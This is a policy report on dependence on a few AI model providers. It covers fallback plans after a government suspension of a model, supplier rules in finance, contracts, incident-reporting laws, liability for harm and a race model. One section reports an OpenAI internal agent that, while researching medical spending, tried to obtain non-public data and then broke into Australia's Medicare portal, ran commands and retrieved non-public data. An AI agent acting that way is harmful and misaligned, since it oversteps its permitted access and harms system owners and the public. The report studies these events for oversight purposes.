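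Customers who wanted a newer model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also had to wait, because the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A plan to switch to whichever provider has the best model would have been little use if both companies' latest models were unavailable for similar reasons.

The models came back in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform the next day, about 18 days after it went offline. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

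Fable 5 also came back with changes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Subscribers on several plans could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable, and after 7 July they had to pay for it separately. A business that kept its old prompts and settings could not assume its software would work exactly as before.

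This was an easy test of replaceability, because Anthropic's other models were still available and few customers had had time to depend on Fable. If the company had shut down every model for 18 days, Datta's team could not have gone back to Opus 4.8.

### A fallback plan for the retailer

Suppose the retailer's support agent handles 100,000 requests a month, or about 3,300 a day, and its managers want to be ready for a shutdown with 90 minutes' notice.

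The programmers first set up a second model from another provider and test it as they would for an ordinary switch. They rerun the tests whenever either model changes and send the second model a small share of live requests every day. They also decide in advance how many errors they would accept in an emergency, since the second model may be good enough to use for a month but not permanently.

The second model should run on a different company's machines, and the retailer needs a way to reach it without its usual cloud account or gateway. The retailer should also keep its own copies of prompts, shoppers' histories and logs. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, head of information security at the software company Dashlane, recommends isolating data in advance for this reason.

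If the second model can't handle all the requests, the retailer reduces its service. Suppose 60% of requests are about where a parcel is, and an ordinary web page can answer them. That leaves about 1,300 requests a day, and if half can wait, around 660 are urgent. The retailer might also stop automatic refunds, because an unfamiliar model could make expensive mistakes.

People then take over what is left. If one worker can handle 60 requests a day, the full load would need 55 workers. A retailer that had kept ten could handle 600 a day, close to the number of urgent requests. The postponed requests would keep accumulating, though, and would reach almost 12,000 after 18 days. The ten workers also need regular practice, because they can't learn the refund rules during the emergency.

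Someone has to decide when to start the switch. The retailer may lose hours if it waits for its provider to confirm a fault, but switching at the first slow reply will cause needless disruption. Chen advises companies to name the person responsible, since no AI agent will be held accountable for what goes wrong.

### Where the plan breaks

Two providers can fail together if they share a supplier. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the web's traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A retailer using one as a backup for the other might have lost both.

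Even an occasional shared fault greatly reduces the value of a second provider. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each provider's outages come from a company they both rely on, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

The backup may also behave differently from how it did when the retailer tested it. Models change so quickly that a test from January may be out of date by June. A new version could be stricter about refunds or more likely to follow instructions hidden in a shopper's message. The retailer would discover this when its staff were already busy.

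A retailer that switches providers can also lose context. If the old provider stores the agent's memory, a shopper who has spent a week trying to resolve a complaint about a broken kettle must explain everything again. Worse, the new agent might repeat a refund the old one had already paid. A daily copy in the retailer's own database would prevent most of this, if its programmers had checked that the new model could use it.

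These preparations don't help if the rival's model has the same safety fault. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's report, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software weaknesses. All the models it tested could write the code that had worried the government. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, a customer who moved to GPT-5.5 for safety would have been no safer in that respect. As with wrong answers, having several providers gives less protection when their models fail in similar ways.

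### Open-weight models as a fallback

A retailer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the provider withdraws it. But the retailer still needs computing power, and in a general shortage it would compete with everyone else for rented chips unless it had already bought its own.

For many tasks, such as answering questions about parcels, an open-weight model would be good enough. In June 2026 the best Chinese models trailed American ones by a few months. Fortune (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out in February and March.

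For harder work the gap was larger. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives scores from a test of how well models write business documents. The test uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win a game. Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, scored 1,266. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points higher than another should win a share of comparisons equal to

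1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Fable 5 would win about 86% of comparisons with GLM-5.2 and 79% with Opus 4.8. A business that lost access to Fable gave up most of Fable's advantage whichever of the two it used instead. Opus 4.8, a closed model, would win only about 63% of comparisons with the open-weight GLM-5.2, so choosing GLM over Opus reduced quality less than losing Fable did.

Comparing token prices can mislead a customer that has to replace a provider in an emergency, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. If GLM-5.2's price per token were a sixth of GPT-5.5's, the task would still cost only about 44% as much. But a customer that had planned its reserve capacity from GPT-5.5's token counts would need more than two and a half times as many tokens as it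 had planned for.

Many regulated businesses may refuse to use a Chinese model. Chen and Soni report that data security concerns have limited the use of GLM-5.2 in banking and similar industries, even though some experts think running it on an American cloud or a company's own servers removes the risk. A bank would have to settle this question with its lawyers long before an emergency.

A retailer that ran the model itself would also have to take over the provider's usual duties. It would have to secure the servers, install fixes, keep logs, watch for misuse and decide what the model should refuse. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, described this to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". A hosting company can do some of the technical work, but then the retailer depends on a supplier again.

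This transfer of duties matters most after a safety failure. If a provider shuts down a model because criminals are misusing it, thousands of customers might start running open-weight models with less monitoring than before. The criminals could do the same, and nobody could cut them off. An open-weight fallback can therefore keep a business running without making other people any safer, and it could put them at greater risk.

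### When the provider leaves

A provider can also cut off one customer while still serving others. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to Claude 3 models that it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that it made little sense to sell Claude to a competitor. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

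Windsurf bought some access to Claude through other hosts, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let programmers connect their own Anthropic accounts. Its planned sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Cognition then bought what remained of the business, and direct access to Claude returned. Windsurf had survived by using more than one provider, though many of its users had wanted Claude specifically.

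Cursor, a larger coding tool, had much longer to prepare. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying the tool with models on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, citing earlier breaches by companies belonging to Elon Musk. It said it was giving the longest notice its contract allowed, 76 days.

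OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the product, which had by then been renamed Grok Build. The agreement added the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and what OpenAI called stronger protections on how SpaceX could use them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

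Neither company published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the new protections dealt with OpenAI's original concern. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses about other motives. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may not have wanted to lose popular models from a product it had just bought for $60 billion. If those guesses are right, the companies needed each other too much to go through with the separation.

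Notice of 76 days would be enough for the retailer's six-week move but too short for the bank, which needed at least 18 weeks. Longer notice would help honest customers, but it would also let a customer the provider didn't trust keep using the model. A provider that finds a customer helping criminals should be able to cut off its access the same day. Commercial disputes seldom need such speed, so a contract could set a different notice period for them.

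A company that fears losing access at short notice might also hesitate to criticise a provider's safety record in public. The makers of coding tools such as Cursor may have reason to fear a cut-off, since they compete with their suppliers' own products. A customer with a tested second provider can criticise more freely.

### Whether a threat to suspend is credible

A government can threaten to suspend a provider that endangers the public. The threat will work only if the provider believes the government would carry it out, and dependence on the provider makes that harder to believe.

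If rivals can expand by 15% at short notice, as in the earlier example, they can absorb all the work of a failed provider with market share s as long as s/(1 − s) is no more than 0.15, which means a share of up to about 13%. If the government suspends a provider with 5% of the market, its customers have to move, but the rivals have room for them. If it suspends one with 40%, the rivals lack the capacity for 31% of the whole market's work.

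Suppose, as an invented example, that every 1% of work left without a provider costs customers $20 million a week. If suspending the large provider left 31% of work without one, a three-week suspension would cost $1.86 billion. If the government expected a fault to do $500 million of harm in those three weeks, it would probably leave the provider running. The provider can make the same calculation, so the threat of suspension gives it less reason to prevent the fault. The threat would be much more credible for a small provider with an equally dangerous model.

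The suspension of Fable 5 seems to be only weak evidence against this. The government acted with almost no warning against a model from the largest provider by Tully and colleagues' figures, but the disruption was small because the model was three days old and customers had other Claude models to fall back on. The government also restored Mythos 5 to American companies and its own agencies before anyone else, which suggests that it was unwilling to do without the model for long.

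A comparable case in aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators around the world grounded in March 2019 after two crashes. The US grounding lasted 20 months. It was very expensive for Boeing and its customers, but fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service and airlines could fly other planes. Regulators would have found it much harder to ground every Boeing aircraft.

A government can make its threat more believable by keeping the measure narrow, such as suspending one model, switching off one dangerous ability or stopping the provider from taking new customers. It also has more freedom to act in the first weeks after a release, before businesses have rebuilt their work around the model. A gradual release would extend that period but also delay any benefits the model brings.

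A narrow order can have wide effects if the provider lacks the means to apply it narrowly. The June order formally applied to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised providers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls would have let American businesses keep working, but everyone would have lost some privacy.

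Fallback plans therefore help governments hold providers accountable, as well as protecting the businesses that make them. If customers could manage for a month without their main provider, a government could suspend it with less disruption, and the provider would have to take the threat of suspension more seriously.

### Rules for critical suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years, because many banks depend on the same few cloud companies. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they rely too heavily on one, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function.

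DORA also gives European authorities direct oversight of suppliers that they designate as critical, based partly on how easily financial firms could replace them. The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, make recommendations and fine it for withholding information. If the supplier ignores a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using its service. They must give the firms time to carry out their exit plans, so this power too depends on the firms having an alternative.

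In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then set binding rules for the services the supplier provides to financial firms, including requirements for testing and incident reports. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has no such powers. In 2023 it published tools for managing dependence on suppliers, and in 2025 it examined how authorities could monitor the financial sector's reliance on a few AI companies.

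| | European Union | United Kingdom | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three European financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury | Nobody |
| Main power over suppliers | Inspections and recommendations | Binding rules | Guidance to authorities |
| Strongest measure | Financial firms must stop using the service | The supplier may not serve financial firms | None |
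| Designations | 19 suppliers in November 2025 | None by January 2026 | Not applicable |

The first European list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three companies that also train AI models. The authorities chose them as suppliers of technology services in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare were not on the list, which came out on the day of Cloudflare's outage. In January 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament complained that the Treasury had not yet designated anyone and urged it to consider AI and cloud companies.

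A bank can depend on a model provider through a supplier that is on the list. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the 19, has agreed with Anthropic to build products based on Claude for banks and other regulated businesses. The authorities can ask such a supplier about its subcontractors, but that gives them a less direct view of the model than overseeing Anthropic would.

Exit plans have the same weakness as the 1,000 retailers' backups. A bank can show that it could move to another provider within 18 weeks, and its supervisor may find the plan convincing, but the plan assumes that the other provider has enough spare capacity. Firms are asked to name alternative suppliers for important services in the European registers. Authorities could therefore count how many banks name each alternative and ask the most popular one how many of those banks it could serve at once.

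## Contracts, disclosure and liability when customers can leave

A bank with a good exit plan can replace a failed provider, but switching doesn't undo the decisions the old model got wrong. It also doesn't compensate anyone the model harmed or establish what caused the harm. Contracts, disclosure laws and courts can help with some of this, but they rely on evidence that a customer who often changes models may not have kept.

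### One fire and three models

Suppose the retailer sends its support agent's work through a router, which in October used three models from three providers. On 5 October the maker of an electric heater recalled several batches because of faulty wiring. Model A summarised the recall notice for the retailer's database and left out one batch number. A week later a shopper asked whether her heater was safe. Model B looked up her order and found its batch number. Model C checked the number against the summary and told her she could keep using the heater. On 20 November the heater caught fire and destroyed her neighbour's flat.

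The retailer's managers find model C's reply and replace that model within days. Replacing it doesn't help the neighbour, and it costs the wrong provider money, because model C reasoned correctly from a false summary. The new model reads the same summary and gives the next shopper the same answer. Forty other shoppers have already received the old reply and have the heater at home, and the retailer still has to find and warn them.

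To find the real cause, an investigator would need records of every step.

| Record | What it shows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Router log with times and request numbers | Which model did each step | The router company or the retailer |
| Exact model version | Which parameters produced the text | The provider, and the retailer if it saved the version name |
| Full input and output | What the model received, including the system prompt, and what it wrote | The retailer, and the provider until it deletes them |
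| Tool permissions on that day | Whether the agent could have checked the heater maker's own website | The retailer |
| History of changes to prompts and settings | Who wrote or approved each instruction | The retailer or the firm that built the agent |

Which company is at fault depends on how the batch came to be left out. If the recall notice listed the batch and model A dropped it, the model's provider is partly at fault, and so is the retailer, which let software summarise a safety notice without checking the summary. An outside firm might share the blame if it had told the model to keep every summary under 50 words. If the notice itself omitted the batch, the heater's maker is responsible.

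A model's name may not show which version was used. Providers often offer a general name that always points to their latest version, so a log entry from the week of an update could refer to either the old version or the new one. Even an exact version name would not have revealed the faults that affected Claude in 2025, because those arose in the servers that ran the model and only the provider's own records could show them.

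Some evidence may be gone before anyone looks for it. A provider that deletes requests after 30 days would have erased model A's work by 4 November, more than two weeks before the fire. Under zero data retention, the provider would never have stored the request. The retailer can keep its own copies, but they won't show what happened inside the provider's systems.

Retiring a model removes another kind of evidence. Because a model's output is partly random, an investigator would want to give model A the same notice several hundred times and count how often it omitted a batch number. Nobody outside the provider can do this once the model has been withdrawn. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would make such a test possible, but the promise doesn't entitle customers to request one.

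Leaving a provider can destroy evidence, because closing an account may cause everything in it to be deleted after a set period. After the fire, the retailer should ask all three providers to preserve their records before it cancels anything.

### Contract terms that give customers a voice

A customer can complain without a contract, but a contract can require the provider to answer. It can also specify in advance which records the provider keeps and who may see them.

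Business contracts commonly require a supplier to report a breach of the customer's own data. The retailer would also want to know about faults in any version it had used, such as a tendency to drop items from lists. A duty to report only breaches of the customer's data would not cover an agent that broke into a stranger's computer, so a customer that wants to know about such failures has to ask for broader wording.

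Audit rights let a customer, or an expert it appoints, inspect how the provider works. Burnat and Davidson point out that the parties may negotiate which data an audit covers and what the auditor can publish, and that these terms can exclude the most important tests. They also cite research showing that a rigorous audit of a frontier system requires internal access, for example to training data and test logs, not just API access. A small retailer could hardly afford such an inspection, so it would benefit more from a right to read the results of one independent audit done for all customers.

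Version pinning keeps a customer on one dated version of a model until the customer chooses to move. This makes tests more meaningful and failures easier to trace, but it can leave the customer with a fault that the provider has already repaired in newer versions. The contract could allow urgent safety repairs as long as the provider records each one and tells the customer.

Providers eventually retire even the model versions that customers have pinned. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That is enough time for a customer to test a replacement, but it doesn't help anyone investigate a claim made a year later. A customer worried about such claims could ask the provider to keep retired versions available to investigators for several years.

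An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs when a third party brings a claim against it. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic indemnified customers against claims that a model had infringed copyright or similar rights. That indemnity would not cover a claim about a fire, for example, and customers often have to indemnify the provider against claims about the customers' own products.

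Both companies' standard terms in 2025 also capped most liability at roughly the fees a customer had paid over the previous year. If the retailer pays $20,000 a month for its models and a fifth of that goes to model A's provider, the cap on that contract is $48,000. If it bought everything from one provider, the cap would be $240,000. Spreading its work across providers makes leaving easier but reduces what the retailer can recover from any one of them. If the neighbour wins $600,000 from the retailer, the retailer will bear at least $552,000 unless another company or an insurer contributes.

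Termination rights matter most to customers that have committed to spend a fixed amount. If a bank has committed $12 million for the year and has spent $4 million when it learns of a serious safety failure, a right to leave without penalty could save it up to $8 million. This term would strengthen market discipline more directly than the others because it makes leaving cheaper when a provider has behaved dangerously. But the bank can use the right only if someone tells it about the failure.

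Large buyers probably have the bargaining power to get some of these terms. Businesses told Kharazian that their contracts rarely assume unusually high spending, and that when they do, providers discount the list price. He thinks such contracts may lower prices without increasing usage.

He mentions discounts but not incident notices or audit rights. This is weak evidence that buyers don't ask for them, because he was answering readers' questions about lock-in, not safety, and relaying what an unstated number of businesses had told him. The dispute over zero data retention shows that large buyers bargain over more than price when their own data is at stake.

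Large buyers still have more incentive to negotiate for discounts than for disclosure. A 10% discount is certain to save $1 million a year for a buyer that spends $10 million. If the buyer instead asks for notice of every serious failure, it gets information that may never affect its business, and much of the benefit goes to other customers and the public. Because a few buyers bring in most of the revenue, one of them could probably win this term for everybody, but it would have to give up some of its own bargaining power.

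### What the law makes providers disclose

Most risk management by AI companies is voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues observed in early 2026 that a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of it compulsory. The European Union and three American states have adopted laws that require reports of serious incidents.

| Law | What providers must report | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
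| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027 |

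The European duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, sets firmer deadlines for a first report. A provider has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

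The American definition is narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. A provider loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its provider to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

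Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The neighbour's fire would fall far below this threshold. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the high threshold and adds that a company need not tell the state when such a risk poses a substantial danger to the public. The company does have to report incidents, but a near miss may go unreported.

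New York and Illinois use the same four categories but start the 72 hours when the provider has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the provider must then alert a suitable authority such as the police.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought the act closer to California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's. Illinois followed on 6 July with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the published safety framework and the independent audits until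 2028, but not incident reports, although one sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as delaying those too.

None of the three state laws requires a provider to tell its customers about an incident. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. In California, officials may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what a company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025).

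The public will get annual summaries instead, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These must be anonymised and must combine information about different incidents. A retailer could learn from a summary that three serious incidents had occurred, but not which provider was responsible.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a report may describe a weakness that criminals could use, and a provider may be more candid with officials than with customers. But these reasons weaken once engineers have fixed the fault. A law could let officials withhold a report until the fault is fixed, then name the provider and the affected versions.

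The penalties are small for companies of this size. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large provider that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois set the same limits. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes. Bad publicity about hiding an incident would probably cost a provider more than the fine, so much of the penalties' effect may depend on how customers react. Both laws also require smaller providers of frontier models to report incidents, but these fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

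### The Medicare breach

Even a strict reporting deadline has no effect until the provider knows what its agent has done. OpenAI took almost two months to discover that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then found a way into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

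| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
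| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where agency staff noticed it about 36 hours later. In the email, OpenAI said the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file.

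OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Customers couldn't react to the breach for 97 days. A business that signed a one-year contract with OpenAI on 1 September did not know about the breach, which the company had recorded at least 20 days earlier. OpenAI's adoption figures for July and August therefore don't measure customers' reaction to it. The delay also left the weakness in the portal unrepaired, so someone else could have exploited it.

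California's reporting duty was already in force, but the breach probably didn't qualify as a critical safety incident because nobody had reported a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The law's fourth category of incident might apply if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself, but the published accounts mainly describe how it broke into someone else's server.

If the breach had qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had until 27 August to report it in California. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. Either report would have gone to state officials in confidence, not to Services Australia or OpenAI's customers.

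A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a provider no reason to look harder for breaches. OpenAI found this one only because it searched through old runs, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Lawmakers could require providers to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems and to warn the owner promptly when an agent gets in without permission.

### Liability to people who aren't customers

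The neighbour whose flat burned down has no contract with the retailer or any provider, so she must rely on tort law, which deals with harm caused outside a contract.

In a negligence claim, she has to show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her loss by that failure. Her case against the retailer is fairly simple, because the retailer let an agent give advice about a fire hazard without anyone checking the summary. Against model A's provider, she would need to show that reasonable testing would have revealed and reduced the fault, and the evidence for that is mostly in the provider's files.

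Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, and often doesn't require proof of carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI in a case about a teenager's death, but that early ruling didn't settle the question for other courts.

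The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive protects individuals, so a person could claim for damaged furniture, but a hospital could not claim for its business losses.

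The new American state laws add little to her case. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law gives victims a right to sue over violations, though both preserve claims under existing law. The New York law also makes clear that a large provider may argue that another person or factor caused the harm.

### The difficulty of proving causation

A civil court normally asks whether a defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. This is hard to answer when even a carefully made model sometimes makes the same mistake. Let r₁ be the error rate of the model the retailer used and r₀ the rate that a careful provider would have achieved. If the careful provider's errors would have happened anyway, the share of errors that carelessness caused is

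(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If investigators can still run model A, they might find that it drops a batch number 12% of the time, compared with 4% for a carefully made model. The share of model A's errors attributable to carelessness would then be 8/12, or 67%, and the neighbour would have a good argument. If model A's rate were 6%, the share would be 33% and she would probably lose, even though the provider's carelessness had raised the risk by half. Some American courts have applied similar reasoning to toxic chemicals by asking whether exposure at least doubled a person's risk of disease.

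She would also have to show that the missing number led to the fire. The provider could argue that the retailer should have checked the summary, or that the shopper would have kept using the heater whatever the agent told her.

Causation is even harder to prove when someone deliberately misuses a model. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's records, the provider could argue that he would have found another way. That argument is stronger if rival models would have helped him too. When every provider has the same weakness, each can make this argument, and the hospital may struggle to prove that the breach would not have happened without any one of them.

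### Whether the provider should pay

Liability could make a provider count harm that its customers ignore. In an earlier example, a $300 million safeguard would have prevented $2 billion of harm to outsiders, but the provider expected to lose only $100 million from departing customers if it went without the safeguard. If the victims had a 20% chance of recovering their full losses, the provider would also expect to pay them $400 million, and the safeguard would be worth buying. Any chance above 10% would be enough. The provider is also the only company that can correct the model for everybody at once.

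Burnat and Davidson reach a similar conclusion about "outcome-linked liability", a penalty that depends on harm rather than on evidence the provider controls. In their example, expected harm is about 0.42 when outsiders bear all of it. Adding an outcome-linked penalty one-fifth the size of the existing evidence-based one would lower expected harm to about 0.22 if the provider paid in proportion to the chance of harm. This assumes that payment follows harm automatically. A real court would still need to know which model was involved and what it did, so the incentive would be weaker wherever records were missing.

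The case against making the provider pay for everything is that customers control much of the risk. Only the retailer knew that its agent would answer questions about fire hazards. A $5,000 yearly check might prevent $20,000 of expected harm, but the retailer would have little reason to pay for it if the provider covered every loss. Heavy liability could also make providers refuse useful medical or security work, and it might drive out smaller companies that couldn't afford insurance, leaving customers with even fewer alternatives. It would be especially hard on makers of open-weight models, who can't correct or withdraw copies that other people run.

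Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters. A provider with $10 billion of assets can't pay for $50 billion of harm, so it has no financial reason to treat that harm as worse than bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

It seems sensible to hold providers responsible for faults that customers can't reasonably detect or repair, and customers for the permissions and checks they control. The neighbour shouldn't have to work out who owes what. A court could let her recover the whole $600,000 from any company legally responsible for the fire, and leave those companies to divide the cost. The businesses that have the records would then have to trace the fault.

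The contracts could still undo much of the effect. If the neighbour sued only the retailer, the $48,000 cap would protect model A's provider from most of the bill, even if its model had caused the fire. Legislators could prevent this by making such caps unenforceable when a customer seeks a contribution towards damages for harm to an outsider. Large customers could also negotiate an exception to the cap, but they would probably have to accept a smaller discount.

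## What a small number of providers means for public oversight

Courts and contracts mostly deal with harm after it has happened. Governments can also inspect providers beforehand, which is easier because there are so few of them. By Menlo's figures, three companies receive almost 90% of what US businesses spend on model APIs. Bengio and colleagues counted only 12 companies that published or updated a plan in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

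### Inspecting three companies or sixty

An agency can inspect each provider more thoroughly when there are fewer of them. If it has 60 inspectors and there are three providers, it can send 20 people to each, including specialists in security, biology and training methods. If there are 60 providers, each gets one inspector, who has to cover all of those subjects. An agreement among providers is also more likely to hold when fewer are involved. If each provider has a 95% chance of keeping a promise for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three providers and 36% with 20.

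A few large providers can have more political influence than many small ones. If a proposed rule would cost the industry $1 billion, a provider that would pay 40% of that would save $400 million by defeating it. One that would pay 1% would save only $10 million, and might leave the lobbying to others. A government may also hesitate to suspend a provider whose customers have no alternative.

Providers also know much more about their models than an agency does. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by outside experts and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder reports that he gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example. The FAA also oversees very few makers of large aircraft, and it let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had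 deceived the FAA about software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes.

An agency with little money would depend on providers even more. ChinaTalk put the funding of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, at $10 million. Anthropic took in about that much every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Licensing can also keep newcomers out. If a licence cost $20 million a year in tests and paperwork, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, but 20% of revenue for a startup with $100 million in sales. Legislators could exempt small companies, though a small company's model might be just as dangerous.

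### A model of a race

The number of providers may also affect how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by reducing safety.

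Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same level of safety. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the extra risk costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, teams take full precautions if there are two of them, but if there are five, they choose a safety level of 0.4 and have a 60% chance of disaster.

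In a second version, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take more risks than strong ones. In a third version, every team knows the others' capabilities, so the leading team needs only enough margin to discourage the second team from overtaking it. Its safety therefore equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster from the formulas when μ is 2.

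| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

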